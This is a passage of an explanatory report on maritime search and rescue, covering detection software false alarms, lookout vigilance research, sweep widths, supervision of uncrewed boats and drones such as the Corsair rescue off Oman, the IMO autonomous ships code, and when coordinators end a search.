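| Share of alerts that are true | 33% | 5% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. Only the base rate, the share of images that show a person, differs. An operator who dismissed every alert in the longer search would be right 95 per cent of the time but would miss the person.

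Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the detector also misses more images of the person. If sensitivity fell to 70 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.05 per cent, the ten-hour search would produce 7 true alerts and 18 false ones, so 28 per cent would be true. That would be an improvement if the detector still caught the person in the other seven images, but not if the three it missed were the only clear views of him.

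The calculation treats each image as an independent trial, but successive images show nearly the same scene. If the ten images were independent, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity would miss the person in all ten only once in ten billion passes. However, if the detector misses someone in the first image because of a dark hood, it will probably miss them in the rest. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity could even find nine out of ten swimmers in every image and always miss the tenth.

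False alerts also cluster. One fishing float that stays in view for nine seconds could cause half of the 18 false alerts in the first hour. Software that groups them into a single alert saves the operator a lot of work. If the 18 alerts came from separate objects and the crew spent two minutes investigating each one, the investigations would take 36 minutes of the hour, and the search plan would have to allow for much less coverage.

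Systems that detect people falling overboard have a similar problem. The international standard ISO 21195 requires them to detect at least 95 per cent of falls and raise no more than one false alarm a day, so that crews are more likely to respond at once, according to Maritime Magazines' *Safety @ Sea*. For a system that examined one image a second, one false alarm a day would be a rate of about 0.001 per cent, hundreds of times lower than in the example. But at that rate, if somebody fell from a ship once in ten years, the crew would still hear more than 3,600 false alarms for each real one.

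Zelim reported a detection rate of 97 per cent in simulated falls overboard, with fewer false alarms than the standard allows, according to longform.social. The figure is the company's own and does not apply to an aircraft searching for somebody who is already adrift.

### What hours of watching do to a lookout

Human lookouts are better than detection software at telling a lobster pot from a person, but their attention fades over time. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, studied this problem because radar operators on wartime patrols were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and reporting the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

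People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. A lookout at sea may search for a whole shift with nobody to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as an airport screener examines baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

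Part of this effect may come from hasty responses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. This suggests people often pressed "nothing there" out of habit and realised their mistake a moment later. A lookout in a moving aircraft can correct such a mistake only by speaking up at once or by replaying a recording.

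The size of the effect may differ at sea, because these volunteers were not searching real water and trained crews can rotate their lookouts and divide the view between them. But the experiments still give a good reason to add software, which examines every image in the same way, however many it has already processed.

An alert could widen the lookout's own search by drawing attention to a patch of sea that nobody was watching. Alerts could also narrow the search if the lookout starts to wait for them. *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained volunteers as they searched noisy images for a target. For some of them, software marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the distracting objects.

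In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but volunteers who had them missed unmarked targets more often than those who worked without them. In the second, the marks were meant to help identify an object, and they neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened performance. In both experiments, volunteers with marks looked at less of the image.

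That is evidence that alerts narrow the search, though it comes from people working alone with still images. On an aircraft, one crew member could handle the alerts while another watched the sea and ignored the screen. A trial could test whether this keeps the lookout's search as wide as it is without alerts.

### Comparing lookouts, software and both

A coastguard deciding whether to buy a detector needs to know how many people lookouts find alone, how many the software finds alone, and how many they find together. The combined figure cannot be calculated from the other two alone. Suppose lookouts find 50 per cent of the people in a test area and the software finds 60 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 80 per cent, because both miss the same person in only 20 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.4). If the lookouts find only people whom the software also finds, the total stays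 at 60 per cent. If alerts distract the lookouts so much that they find only a fifth of the people the software misses, the total is 68 per cent.

A fair trial would test all three arrangements with the same mannequins in the same sea state, without telling the crews how many there were or where they were. It would also need long stretches with no mannequins, since crews who expect a target every few minutes stay more alert than they would in a real search.

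During Canada's national search and rescue exercise, Zelim ran its ZOE detection software on drone video, alongside the volunteer air search association CASARA and the Royal Canadian Air Force. OE Digital's *Zelim Showcases Its MOB Detection Solution in Canada* describes how ZOE detected a mannequin in the water and alerted the operator. ZOE correctly did not mark the buoys, lobster pots and reflections that human searchers and other detection software had marked as possible people.

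This is encouraging, because a detector needs to tell a person from a lobster pot. But the account promotes the company's product, and finding one mannequin shows that the software can work, not how often it does. Comparing ZOE with the human searchers would require knowing how many mannequins each had a chance to see, at what distance and in what waves.

Claims that software is better than people need the same scrutiny. *Wave of the future*, published by DASA, the British government's defence innovation fund, presents ZOE as much more accurate and consistent than human eyes, but DASA helped pay for ZOE's development. In the article by Maritime Magazines, a Zelim director says coastguards assume a 20 per cent chance of detection on each search pass. No single figure applies to every search, because the chance depends on the object, the sea and how far away the aircraft passes.

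### Lateral range curves and the LOOKOUT proposal

Search planners account for distance with a lateral range curve, which gives the probability of detecting an object at each lateral range. The lateral range is the distance between the searcher and the object at the closest point of the pass. The area under the curve on both sides of the track is the sweep width, which planners use in the detection formula.

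Suppose a system detects 80 per cent of the people within 0.05 nautical miles of the track, 40 per cent of those between 0.05 and 0.10, 10 per cent of those between 0.10 and 0.15, and nobody farther away.

sweep width = 2 × 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.13 nautical miles

The Canadian search and rescue manual gives a sweep width of 0.1 nautical miles for a visual search for a person in the water, according to Wings Magazine. In a 2016 demonstration, ViDAR detected a person at 1.9 nautical miles, but that was a best distance and isn't directly comparable with a sweep width. If the system detected only one person in a hundred between 1.8 and 1.9 nautical miles, that band would add just 0.002 nautical miles to the sweep width. Nobody can calculate the curve of detection probability against distance without knowing how often the system missed people.

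Researchers have long produced such curves for human lookouts. From September 1978, the U.S. Coast Guard's R&D Center anchored small boats and life rafts at known positions and sent out cutters, boats, helicopters and aeroplanes to look for them. A microwave ranging system recorded where every searcher had been, so analysts could work out how close the searchers had come to each target, including those they missed.

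These curves do not always apply to other settings. Planners on the Great Lakes used the same values for ice as for open water until the Coast Guard tested helicopters and airboats on the frozen lakes. In February 2013, crews searched an 8-by-8-mile area near Green Bay for 20 objects that represented people and snowmobiles. According to the Coast Guard, the results supported a larger sweep width on ice than in water. By contrast, when the Coast Guard's R&D Center compared two types of helicopter whose crews used night-vision goggles, it found no statistically significant difference in search performance.

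The U.S. Coast Guard now wants comparable data for detection software. Its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2022) announced a plan to evaluate automated detection with the service's optical sensors. A later agreement with Zelim aimed to develop an objective way to compare such software with accepted standards. Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Assessing AI Tool To Aid Search And Rescue Operations* reports that the Coast Guard gave notice on 26 October 2026 of a proposed agreement with LOOKOUT, a marine vision software company.

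According to ExecutiveGov, the assessment would test automated target detection and seek "a reliable coverage factor" to support data-based lateral range curves. Search theory ordinarily works in the opposite order, from the curve to the sweep width and then to coverage. Either way, the Coast Guard needs these numbers before a planner can use the software properly. SAROPS cannot calculate the spacing between search legs from a vendor's assurance that a camera sees better than a person. Overestimating the sweep width would distort the program's calculations in the same way as entering a boat as the search object when the person is in the water.

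Under this initial proposal, the Coast Guard would supply staff and video, the company would help to install the software, and both would work on a summary report. The Coast Guard invited comments until 25 November and remained open to other companies. It has also sought vessels to support search and rescue field experiments between September 2026 and October 2027, according to its *Marine Vessel Support Services for Search and Rescue (SAR) Field Exercises* (2026). These experiments could provide the known targets needed for a lateral range curve.

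The measurements will be harder to use because the Coast Guard wants a system that accepts video from different sources, and a curve measured with one camera at one altitude may not hold for a different camera or altitude. Software also changes more often than human eyesight. Under a separate agreement proposed by the U.S. Coast Guard (2025), engineers would alter the software between rounds of data collection, so a curve from an early round might not describe the final version.

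A lateral range curve also leaves out false alarms. A detector that raised an alert on every image would have a perfect curve but be useless, so the assessment would have to report false alerts per hour alongside the curve. It would also have to state whether a detection means that the software raised an alert or that an operator confirmed it. If operators dismiss one correct alert in five, a curve based on alerts alone will overstate what the crew can find.

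### Two prototypes with different roles for people

Two prototypes reported in 2026 differ in how much they leave to an operator. Students at the Indian Naval Academy built one of them, a pair of drones. A quadcopter searches with optical and thermal cameras, and a detector from the YOLO family marks possible people in its video. A six-rotor aircraft then carries a lifebuoy to the position. One of the developers, Midshipman Sudhanshu Tanwar, said that the lifebuoy drops only when an operator commands it, according to Asianet Newsable.

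This arrangement protects against false alarms. The delivery drone can lift only 2.5 kilograms, so it may carry only one lifebuoy, which would be wasted if dropped beside a fishing float. But the command doesn't help a swimmer the detector missed unless the operator is also watching the video.

The delivery drone also uses battery power while it waits for the command. It has a maximum speed of 40 kilometres an hour and can fly for 25 minutes, so it can travel about 17 kilometres, which is not enough to reach the edge of its stated 10-kilometre operating radius and return. At 8 kilometres, the round trip takes 24 minutes and leaves the operator one minute to decide. The developers could avoid this by having the operator confirm the sighting from the quadcopter's video before the delivery drone takes off. The published account gives specifications but no detection results.

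The Technical University of Denmark is developing a drone that would launch from a ship when somebody falls overboard. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes it as aiding rescues "without human intervention". Once a person has confirmed that somebody is overboard, the drone would take off, choose its route, identify the casualty and drop an inflatable life jacket with a GPS transmitter. People would still have to recover the casualty. Removing the operator from the search saves time when the crew is busy turning the ship and lowering a boat. But if the drone mistakes a float for a swimmer, it could drop the life jacket in the wrong place and guide the rescue boat there.

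DTU's *Drones to the rescue* (2026) reports that, judging by test results so far, the drone would locate more than 80 per cent of people in distress. The team's paper, *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident*, reports a similar figure from simulations in which the drone started searching between 5 and 20 minutes after the fall overboard. The best search method found, on average, 97 per cent of people in a wind of 5 metres per second and 65 per cent in a wind of 25 metres per second.

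The simulation tests the search route much more than the detector. The simulated detector has a fixed chance of recognising a person in each frame, runs at 30 frames a second, and never raises a false alarm. If that chance is 30 per cent, the probability of missing somebody in all ten frames of a third of a second of video is below 3 per cent. This is why a perfect detector raised the average success rate only from 80 to 83 per cent. At sea, the hood or glare that hides a swimmer in one frame will usually hide them in the next, so a poor detector would lower the success rate far more than the simulation suggests.

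The team has also flown the drone over the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, to search for a mannequin in a heated vest. The vest gives the thermal camera a warm target, but a person who has been in cold water for twenty minutes, in wet clothes and with only their head above the surface, may show much less heat.

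## Remote control and supervision of uncrewed aircraft and boats

Once the deckhand is found, he still has to be taken out of the water. If the nearest lifeboat is an hour away, an uncrewed boat or aircraft already in the area may reach him first, and sending it puts no rescuer at risk. But because it has no crew to look over the side, the craft depends on its own software and on an operator who may be in another country, connected by a radio or satellite link that can fail.

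### Steering, supervising and letting the craft act

An operator can steer an uncrewed craft directly, or set a route and supervise while the software steers (supervised autonomy). With more autonomy, the software also takes steps that affect the casualty, such as dropping a raft, without a person's approval.

| Arrangement | What the operator sees | What the craft does alone | If the link fails |
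|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | Live video, chart, speed and heading | Holds the speed and heading that the operator last set | Nobody is steering, so the craft needs a preset response, such as stopping or returning |
| Supervised autonomy | Map with position and route, alerts, video when needed | Follows the route, avoids other vessels, marks possible people | It can carry on with its plan, but nobody can correct it or read its alerts |
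| Action without approval | A report of what the craft is doing or has done | Chooses an action and carries it out | It can act as before, but nobody ashore knows what it did or where |

One craft can work in all three ways within an hour. An operator might let a boat follow its own route to the search area, steer it by hand for the last hundred metres, and let the software stop the propellers without approval if a person comes close. The U.S. Navy plans to use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to formally define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do independently, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026).

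Labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not reliably describe what the person and the system each do. *A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for direct remote control, in which an operator steers a search drone by pointing left or right rather than approving actions the system proposes. In tests on recorded video of real people, the software misread about one gesture in five without retraining, so the drone could turn the wrong way even with an operator fully "in the loop".

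Distance limits direct control even when the link works. A boat at 35 knots covers 18 metres a second. If the video reaches the operator half a second late, the boat is 9 metres ahead of where the video shows it, and the operator's command then takes more time to reach the boat.

No single response to a lost link is safe in every situation. A boat that stops in a shipping lane becomes an obstacle, but a boat beside a swimmer should stop its propellers at once. A boat preset to return home would leave behind a person it had just found, and one preset to hold position might run its thrusters next to them. A drone that hovers until the link returns may not have enough battery left to get back. Somebody has to choose the response before the mission and change it when the craft moves from searching to rescuing.

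### The Corsair recovery off Oman

In the early hours of 9 June 2026, local time, a U.S. Army Apache helicopter went down off the coast of Oman. A Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat made by the Texas company Saronic, picked up the helicopter's two crew members. According to gCaptain, this appears to be the first publicly reported recovery of people by an uncrewed surface vessel. There is little evidence to support the many accounts that credit the boat's artificial intelligence.

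The best evidence comes from U.S. Central Command, which is in charge of American forces in the Middle East. Its first release, published by DVIDS as *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026), does not mention a boat or autonomy. It credits the region's naval command and the 82nd Airborne Division with leading the rescue and lists Task Force 59, the naval unit that operates the Corsairs, among the supporting units.

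Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told reporters that the boat had picked up the two soldiers and carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. Air Force assets and parts of the 82nd Airborne had assisted in the search, according to Al-Monitor (2026). According to a US official cited in ABC News' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026), the boat located the soldiers, who were then able to board it.

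It is less clear who or what steered the boat. AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that military officials told US media an operator piloted it remotely. *Apache Down in the Strait of Hormuz* (O'Shea, 2026) also describes a remote pilot and adds that the boat followed the signal from the crew's rescue beacon, but it names no source for either detail. If a beacon did guide the boat, most of the searching was over before it set out, but the missing deckhand in the earlier example may have no beacon to follow.

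Two technology sites describe what the Corsair can do, not what it did in the rescue. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* suggests, based on the boat's general features, that its ability to spot and track objects automatically would have helped to find the soldiers. SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas* describes an interface in which operators click on a map to set objectives and a route. Planning a mission that way would be supervised autonomy, but the boat may also accept direct steering, so the description does not show which the operator used.

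OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is the least reliable account of the rescue and makes the largest claim. According to its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, the boat "autonomously located and rescued" the pilots. A count of autonomous rescues based on such entries would include this one, even though officials said a person was piloting the boat. The evidence supports calling this a remotely piloted rescue, although software may have handled part of the journey or marked the soldiers on a screen.

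The timing is also uncertain. ABC News reports that the crash happened at 7:33 p.m. Eastern time, but Central Command's release gives that as the time of the rescue. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), which draws on Reuters, puts the crash at about 3 a.m. local time, or 7 p.m. Eastern. If the crash happened then and the rescue at 7:33, the soldiers were in the water for about half an hour, which contradicts the "approximately two hours" in Central Command's release. 7:33 is therefore more likely to be the time of the crash. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) reports that the boat arrived roughly two hours after the crash. A coastguard would want to know how much of that time was spent deciding, travelling and searching, because an uncrewed boat can shorten only some of those delays.

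Proximity was one reason for choosing the boat. TWZ reports that Hawkins told the Wall Street Journal that rescuers use "the best asset that is the closest and the quickest". TWZ suggests stationing such boats along flight paths in advance, which may be their greatest value to rescuers. A Corsair at its top speed of 35 knots could cover up to 70 nautical miles in the two hours after an alert, but one in port 200 miles away could not arrive in that time.

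The soldiers were also unusually easy to rescue because they were conscious, in warm water, and fit enough to climb aboard. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told AFP that these boats do surveillance and "aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue". Stars and Stripes (2026) points out that a robotic craft without medics would be of limited use to someone with severe injuries. The deckhand has been in cold water for two hours, and his arms and legs may no longer work, so he might drown even if a boat stopped right beside him.

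In a second case, Central Command confirmed that its forces had rescued an F-16 pilot who ejected near Oman on 4 December. Khaleej Times' *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter jet downed near Iran* (2026) attributes the claim that a Corsair made the pickup to an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. Two successes are not enough to calculate a success rate, which also requires the number of times a boat went out and found nobody.

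### Six Saildrones on the Great Lakes

Between April and November 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard evaluated six Saildrone Voyagers on the Great Lakes. These 33-foot sailing boats have a small auxiliary motor and carry radar, weather instruments, an optical camera and equipment for exchanging identification signals with ships. Human operators in control centres across three time zones piloted every boat remotely, day and night, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026).

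The Department of War's preview, *Coast Guard Great Lakes District Set to Use Autonomous Sail Drones*, instead describes boats with collision-avoidance AI that operators monitor continuously and can control manually if needed. That is supervised autonomy, whereas "remotely piloted" suggests that a person steers. The descriptions could both be true if operators set the courses and watched the traffic while software did the routine steering.

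Steering six boats by hand takes six people at a time, or 18 a day in eight-hour shifts, while supervising them might take one or two at a time. Neither description includes the number of operators on duty or how often they had to intervene, so it is unclear how much the software did.

The Coast Guard describes the boats monitoring the lakes but reports no rescues by them. They measured wind, waves, water temperature and air pressure so that rescue crews could know the conditions offshore before leaving the pier. These measurements could also help search planners, who might otherwise have only a forecast to put into a drift simulation. Data on normal traffic help watchstanders, the staff on duty ashore, notice when a vessel is drifting towards shoals, but they still have to send a crew.

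The Coast Guard says the boats will help it spot emergencies faster across the lakes' 94,000 square miles. If a camera stands 5 metres above the water, its horizon is about 5 miles away, so the cameras on all six boats together cover less than 1 per cent of the lakes' surface. They could detect a swimmer only at much shorter distances. Radar and identification signals reach farther, but neither is likely to reveal a person in the water.

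The Coast Guard plans another test in spring 2027. It could measure the benefit to rescue by counting how often a boat reported a vessel in trouble before anyone called for help, and how often such reports were wrong.

### How many craft one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use two quantities to estimate how many uncrewed craft one operator can handle. Neglect time is how long a craft can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before leaving it alone again.

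number of craft = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a boat can run alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise seven boats, attending to the other six while the first runs alone. If the operator also has to check possible sightings, and each boat then needs 90 seconds of attention, the limit falls to three boats.

These times are invented but plausible. The detector in the earlier one-hour example raised 18 false alerts, or one every 200 seconds on average. A boat that carried it could rarely run for much more than three minutes before somebody had to look at a picture. Better steering software would not extend that time, because the alerts would still need checking.

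At the limit of seven boats, the operator has no time to spare, because giving each boat 30 seconds fills the whole 210-second cycle. If one boat then finds an object that takes five minutes to identify, and which may be only a fishing float, each of the other six has to wait four and a half minutes longer than planned. If those boats stop while they wait, the search loses 27 boat-minutes.

Queues form even without such a sighting, because several boats can need help at once. In a standard queueing calculation, if neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 180 and 30 seconds (exponentially distributed), each of the seven boats waits an average of about 48 seconds for the operator, even though the operator is idle for nearly a fifth of the time. With three boats and interactions averaging 90 seconds, the average wait is 72 seconds. The delay may not matter for a boat crossing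 empty water, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels nearly a kilometre in 48 seconds, leaving the possible swimmer well behind.

The calculation still assumes that the vehicles' requests for help are unrelated. If the wind rises and whitecaps cover the search area, every detector may start raising false alerts at once. A boat's neglect time also depends on where it is, since a craft that needs no attention in open water may need it constantly in a harbour entrance.

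The formula also leaves out loss of awareness. An operator who returns to a boat after three minutes has to work out where it is, what it has searched and why it has raised an alert. If this takes 20 seconds, the interaction time rises from 30 to 50 seconds and the limit drops from 7 craft to 4. The formula also counts only how many craft the operator can attend to, so an operator who dismisses every alert after a quick glance appears able to manage a large fleet because the interaction time is very short.

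Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested how well people supervise several aircraft at once, although the task was military. They asked 25 students, most of them in officer training, to protect a convoy while three simulated drones scanned its route for missiles. Computer-simulated operators flew the drones, and each participant acted as their commander, following several large displays and giving orders. Twice in every trial, the experimenters took the participant away to do something else, then brought them back when they had to make a decision.

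In half of the trials, an eye tracker followed the participant's gaze, and the display highlighted any important change, such as the loss of a drone, that the participant had not looked at within three seconds. Participants performed significantly better with these cues, even though 88 per cent did not notice them. Because the cues appeared only when a participant had not looked at a change, the improvement suggests that people were missing important changes even with only three aircraft to follow.

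The experiment does not test the formula, because the number of drones never changed. Students protecting a convoy from missiles may also behave differently from trained operators looking for a swimmer. A closer test would have coastguard operators search a simulated sea with two, four and six craft, and compare how many people they miss with each number.

### Taking control back

Supervised autonomy relies on the operator being able to take over when the software cannot handle a situation. Twenty seconds is a plausible takeover time for someone already at the controls. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues cite studies that suggest about 20 seconds or more when the person is in the control room. In 20 seconds, a boat travels about 360 metres at 35 knots and about 50 metres at 5 knots, a sensible speed for approaching a swimmer. Even 50 metres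 is far enough to run over someone the operator has not yet noticed.

A person who is not at the controls takes much longer to respond. Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about times when junior officers had called them to the bridge. For the captain, a ship under a junior officer resembles an autonomous one because it runs without him until something goes wrong. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and some gave figures as high as 10 minutes. A boat at 35 knots would cover about 1.7 nautical miles in 2.9 minutes.

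The captains estimated that, on average, they had needed 3.1 minutes for their most stressful call and had 8.1 minutes available, but a captain who needed 10 minutes would have been too late. Experience made almost no difference to the times they reported.

All of these figures come from captains' memories, and the captains may have responded more slowly than they remember. They also had to walk to the bridge, while an operator ashore may already be sitting at a console. The figures are therefore more relevant to a service that keeps one operator on duty and calls a second from another room, or from home, when two craft need help at once.

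The captains' reports about handovers may carry over better. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 found the officer's handover effective, and only one found it ineffective. Eighteen found the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment effective, and 11 found them ineffective. A junior officer can explain that a fishing boat has ignored two radio calls and seems about to turn, but an operator who takes over from software gets only the information its designers chose to display, at least at first.

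### The last few metres

In *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025) found that steering towards a person in the water is harder than steering a course. The study used MF Estelle, a small automated ferry in Stockholm that normally crosses a 700-metre canal by itself while one operator aboard monitors it. Three mariners took part in drills with a life vest standing in for the casualty.

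In two drills, the operator worked alone, as on an ordinary crossing. He had to manoeuvre from the bridge, then go out on deck and prepare a rescue sling, and by then the vest had drifted away. In one of these drills, he used the automatic positioning system to hold the ferry nearby but forgot to cut the power before reaching for the vest. The system suddenly restarted the thrusters, which pushed the vest away. It was keeping the ferry in place, as intended, and had no information that a person was supposed to be alongside. An instruction to hold position after a lost link could endanger a swimmer for the same reason.

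In the third drill, one mariner steered from a simulated remote operations centre, a room ashore from which people monitor or control ships. The researchers blocked the view from the bridge windows and left him with camera feeds, a chart and data from a laser scanner. He struggled to find the vest on the cameras, and the scanner did not detect it. The mariner on deck began calling out bearings and distances to guide him, but they still needed several attempts.

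Remote steering helped by letting the mariner on deck stay at the rescue gate and prepare the sling early, but watching the vest at the same time was difficult, and he occasionally lost sight of it. The arrangement therefore moved work from one person to another, and the remote operator still depended on somebody at the scene. A boat with no crew has nobody to call out bearings or work a sling. Off Oman, the soldiers partly made up for this by climbing aboard themselves.

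One drill with a remote operator cannot show how often such rescues would fail. A life vest is lighter than a person and drifts faster, and the participants thought it was harder to see. But the drills took place in daylight and fairly good weather, and the "remote" operator could feel the ferry move and the thrusters vibrate. An operator ashore would not feel these movements and might have to work in the dark.

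### The autonomous ships code and the duty to assist

An uncrewed craft may also come across an emergency that nobody sent it to. When the rescue coordination centre relays the deckhand's Mayday, the nearest vessel could one day be a cargo ship with no crew.

The International Maritime Organization adopted its first global code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), at a committee meeting held from 13 to 22 May 2026. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, it applies to cargo ships under remote or autonomous control and aims to make them as safe as conventional ones. These ships must also comply with existing conventions, including the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The code covers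 neither small naval boats such as the Corsair nor Saildrones that collect weather data.

The organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, states can try out the voluntary code, and a working group will plan how to gather experience with it.

Under the code, the master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not aboard. This makes it clear who is accountable, but a master ashore could have full authority and too little information to use it, as the coordinator at Dover did in 2021. Baird Maritime lists several relevant chapters in the draft, including ones on connectivity, remote operations, alert management, search and rescue, and manning, training and watchkeeping.

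The duty to help people in distress is much older than the code. SOLAS and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea both place it on the master. Broadly, a master who learns that people are in distress at sea and is in a position to help must go to them with all speed. The law of the sea convention does not require a master to put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger. Under SOLAS, a master who cannot help, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary in the circumstances, need not go but must record the reason in the log.

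A ship without crew could meet much of this duty if somebody ashore learns of the emergency. A distress call by short-range radio reaches nearby ships but may not reach a remote operations centre hundreds of miles away, so the ship would have to forward it. The centre's staff would then have to act on it. A crew aboard might not act either; the *Flamant*'s crew did not respond to the Mayday relay in the Channel.

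Once the operators have diverted the ship, it could search with its cameras and radar, relay messages between the casualty and the coordination centre, and shelter a raft from the wind and waves with its hull. For vessels with nobody aboard, Bram and colleagues suggest automatically launched lifebuoys or automated rescue rafts, though their effectiveness still needs investigation. A raft beside the deckhand could keep him alive until a helicopter arrives, if he has the strength to climb in.

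Lifting a person out of the water is the hardest part of a crew's rescue work to replace. A loaded Corsair sits low in the water, but the deck of a cargo ship may be many metres above the surface. Crewed cargo ships have the same problem, though their crews can lower a boat or go down to help someone who cannot hold on to a ladder.

The duty therefore depends on whether a ship counts as "in a position to help" when its owner has built it without the means to recover people. If the lack of a crew is an excuse, owners can shed part of the duty by removing the crew, and shipping routes far from any lifeboat will have fewer vessels able to rescue anyone. If it is not, these ships will need recovery equipment that works without people on board, and nobody has yet shown that such equipment is good enough for an unconscious casualty. A requirement to go to the scene, search, report and release a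 raft would be a workable minimum, since a remote operator can do all of it.

The answer also matters to the search mission coordinator, who sees the nearest ships on a vessel-tracking display. If an uncrewed cargo ship is 20 minutes from the deckhand, the coordinator may hold back a lifeboat that needs an hour. That would be a mistake if the ship can find him but cannot lift him out, so the display would have to show that nobody is aboard, or the shore operators would have to tell the coordinator.

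## Deciding when to end a search

By the following afternoon, nobody has found the deckhand. The helicopter has flown several searches, the area where he could be has grown, and his family is waiting for news. The search mission coordinator has to decide whether to send the helicopter out again. If the coordinator stops too soon, the deckhand may die within reach of rescuers. But each flight puts the crew at risk and uses an aircraft that the next caller may need.

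### What the coordinator weighs

Under the IAMSAR Manual, an unsuccessful search may end when more effort cannot appreciably raise the chance of finding survivors, or when there is no longer a reasonable probability that the missing person is alive. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Search Suspension & Termination* (2021) gives HM Coastguard staff the same two grounds.

The first ground depends on the cumulative probability of success, the chance that all the searches so far would have found the person. For repeated searches of one area, leaving drift aside:

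cumulative success = containment × (1 − (1 − detection)^number of searches)

In the earlier worked example, a planner entered a boat as the search object although its owner was in the water. After five searches of the same area, the figures would be as follows.

| After five failed searches | Boat entered by mistake | Person in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability of success | 0.79 | 0.47 |
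| Chance that the object is still in the area | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a sixth search succeeds | 0.03 | 0.10 |

*Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool* (Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2009) reports, from interviews with staff at American command centres, that a coordinator may suspend a search when the next sortie's chance of success falls to a few per cent, or perhaps below 1 per cent. The planner who entered a boat would see a 3 per cent chance and could reasonably stop, although the real chance is 10 per cent.

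Even a correct cumulative figure is easy to misread. In this example it can never exceed 0.8, because there was a 20 per cent chance that the person was outside the area. A figure close to 0.8 is a good reason to search elsewhere, but it is not evidence of whether the person is alive.

The decision also depends on how likely the person is to be alive. If a sortie has a 10 per cent chance of finding the person, and the person has a 30 per cent chance of being alive, the chance of a live rescue is about 3 per cent.

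New reports can change either factor. An overturned boat or an oil slick inside the search area suggests the planner chose the right place. If the boat carried lifejackets and none turn up among the debris, people may be wearing them and floating somewhere the crews have already searched. The U.S. Coast Guard calls a halted case "Active Search Suspended Pending Further Developments" and keeps it open, so a coordinator can resume the search if new evidence shows the earlier information was wrong.

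The remaining resources also matter, because the search area grows while crews tire and aircraft need maintenance. A sortie may then have a low chance of success only because one helicopter has to cover ten times as much water as on the first day.

Some influences on the decision have little to do with the missing person. According to Turner and colleagues, searches generally continued until media attention subsided, and a family that gained a prominent politician's support could expect an extra day of searching. Staff acknowledged that these extra searches did not find anyone. By custom, they also searched until the next dusk before considering suspension. British staff are instructed not to stop just because it is dark.

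### Who may stop a search

Countries divide the authority to end a search differently. In 2009, U.S. Coast Guard policy left the decision with the search mission coordinator and recommended a checklist that included whether crews had searched the correct place for the correct object. Under the Australian procedure described by Surf Life Saving NSW, the incident controller must recommend suspending the search and the search and rescue authority must agree.

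HM Coastguard's coordinator must decide when to end a search jointly with the tactical and strategic commanders, as appropriate, after consulting the rescue crews, the on-scene coordinator and the next of kin. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency also requires a review of the search plans, the coverage, the accuracy of the information and the missing person's chances of survival. Staff must record their reasons. Commanders who see only the cumulative probability of success could still fail to notice that the search plan assumed the wrong search object.

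### What cold water does to a person

Survival models deal mainly with hypothermia, but many people die before it sets in. Professor Tipton, the survival expert, described three phases in his evidence to the Cranston Inquiry (2025).

The first is cold shock, in which a sudden drop in skin temperature causes a gasp of 2 to 3 litres, followed by uncontrollable rapid breathing. About 1.5 litres of inhaled water can be enough to drown a person weighing 75 kilograms, so this gasp may be fatal if the mouth is under water. The response peaks within a minute and fades after two or three. Tipton attributed roughly 60 per cent of annual immersion deaths in the UK to cold shock.

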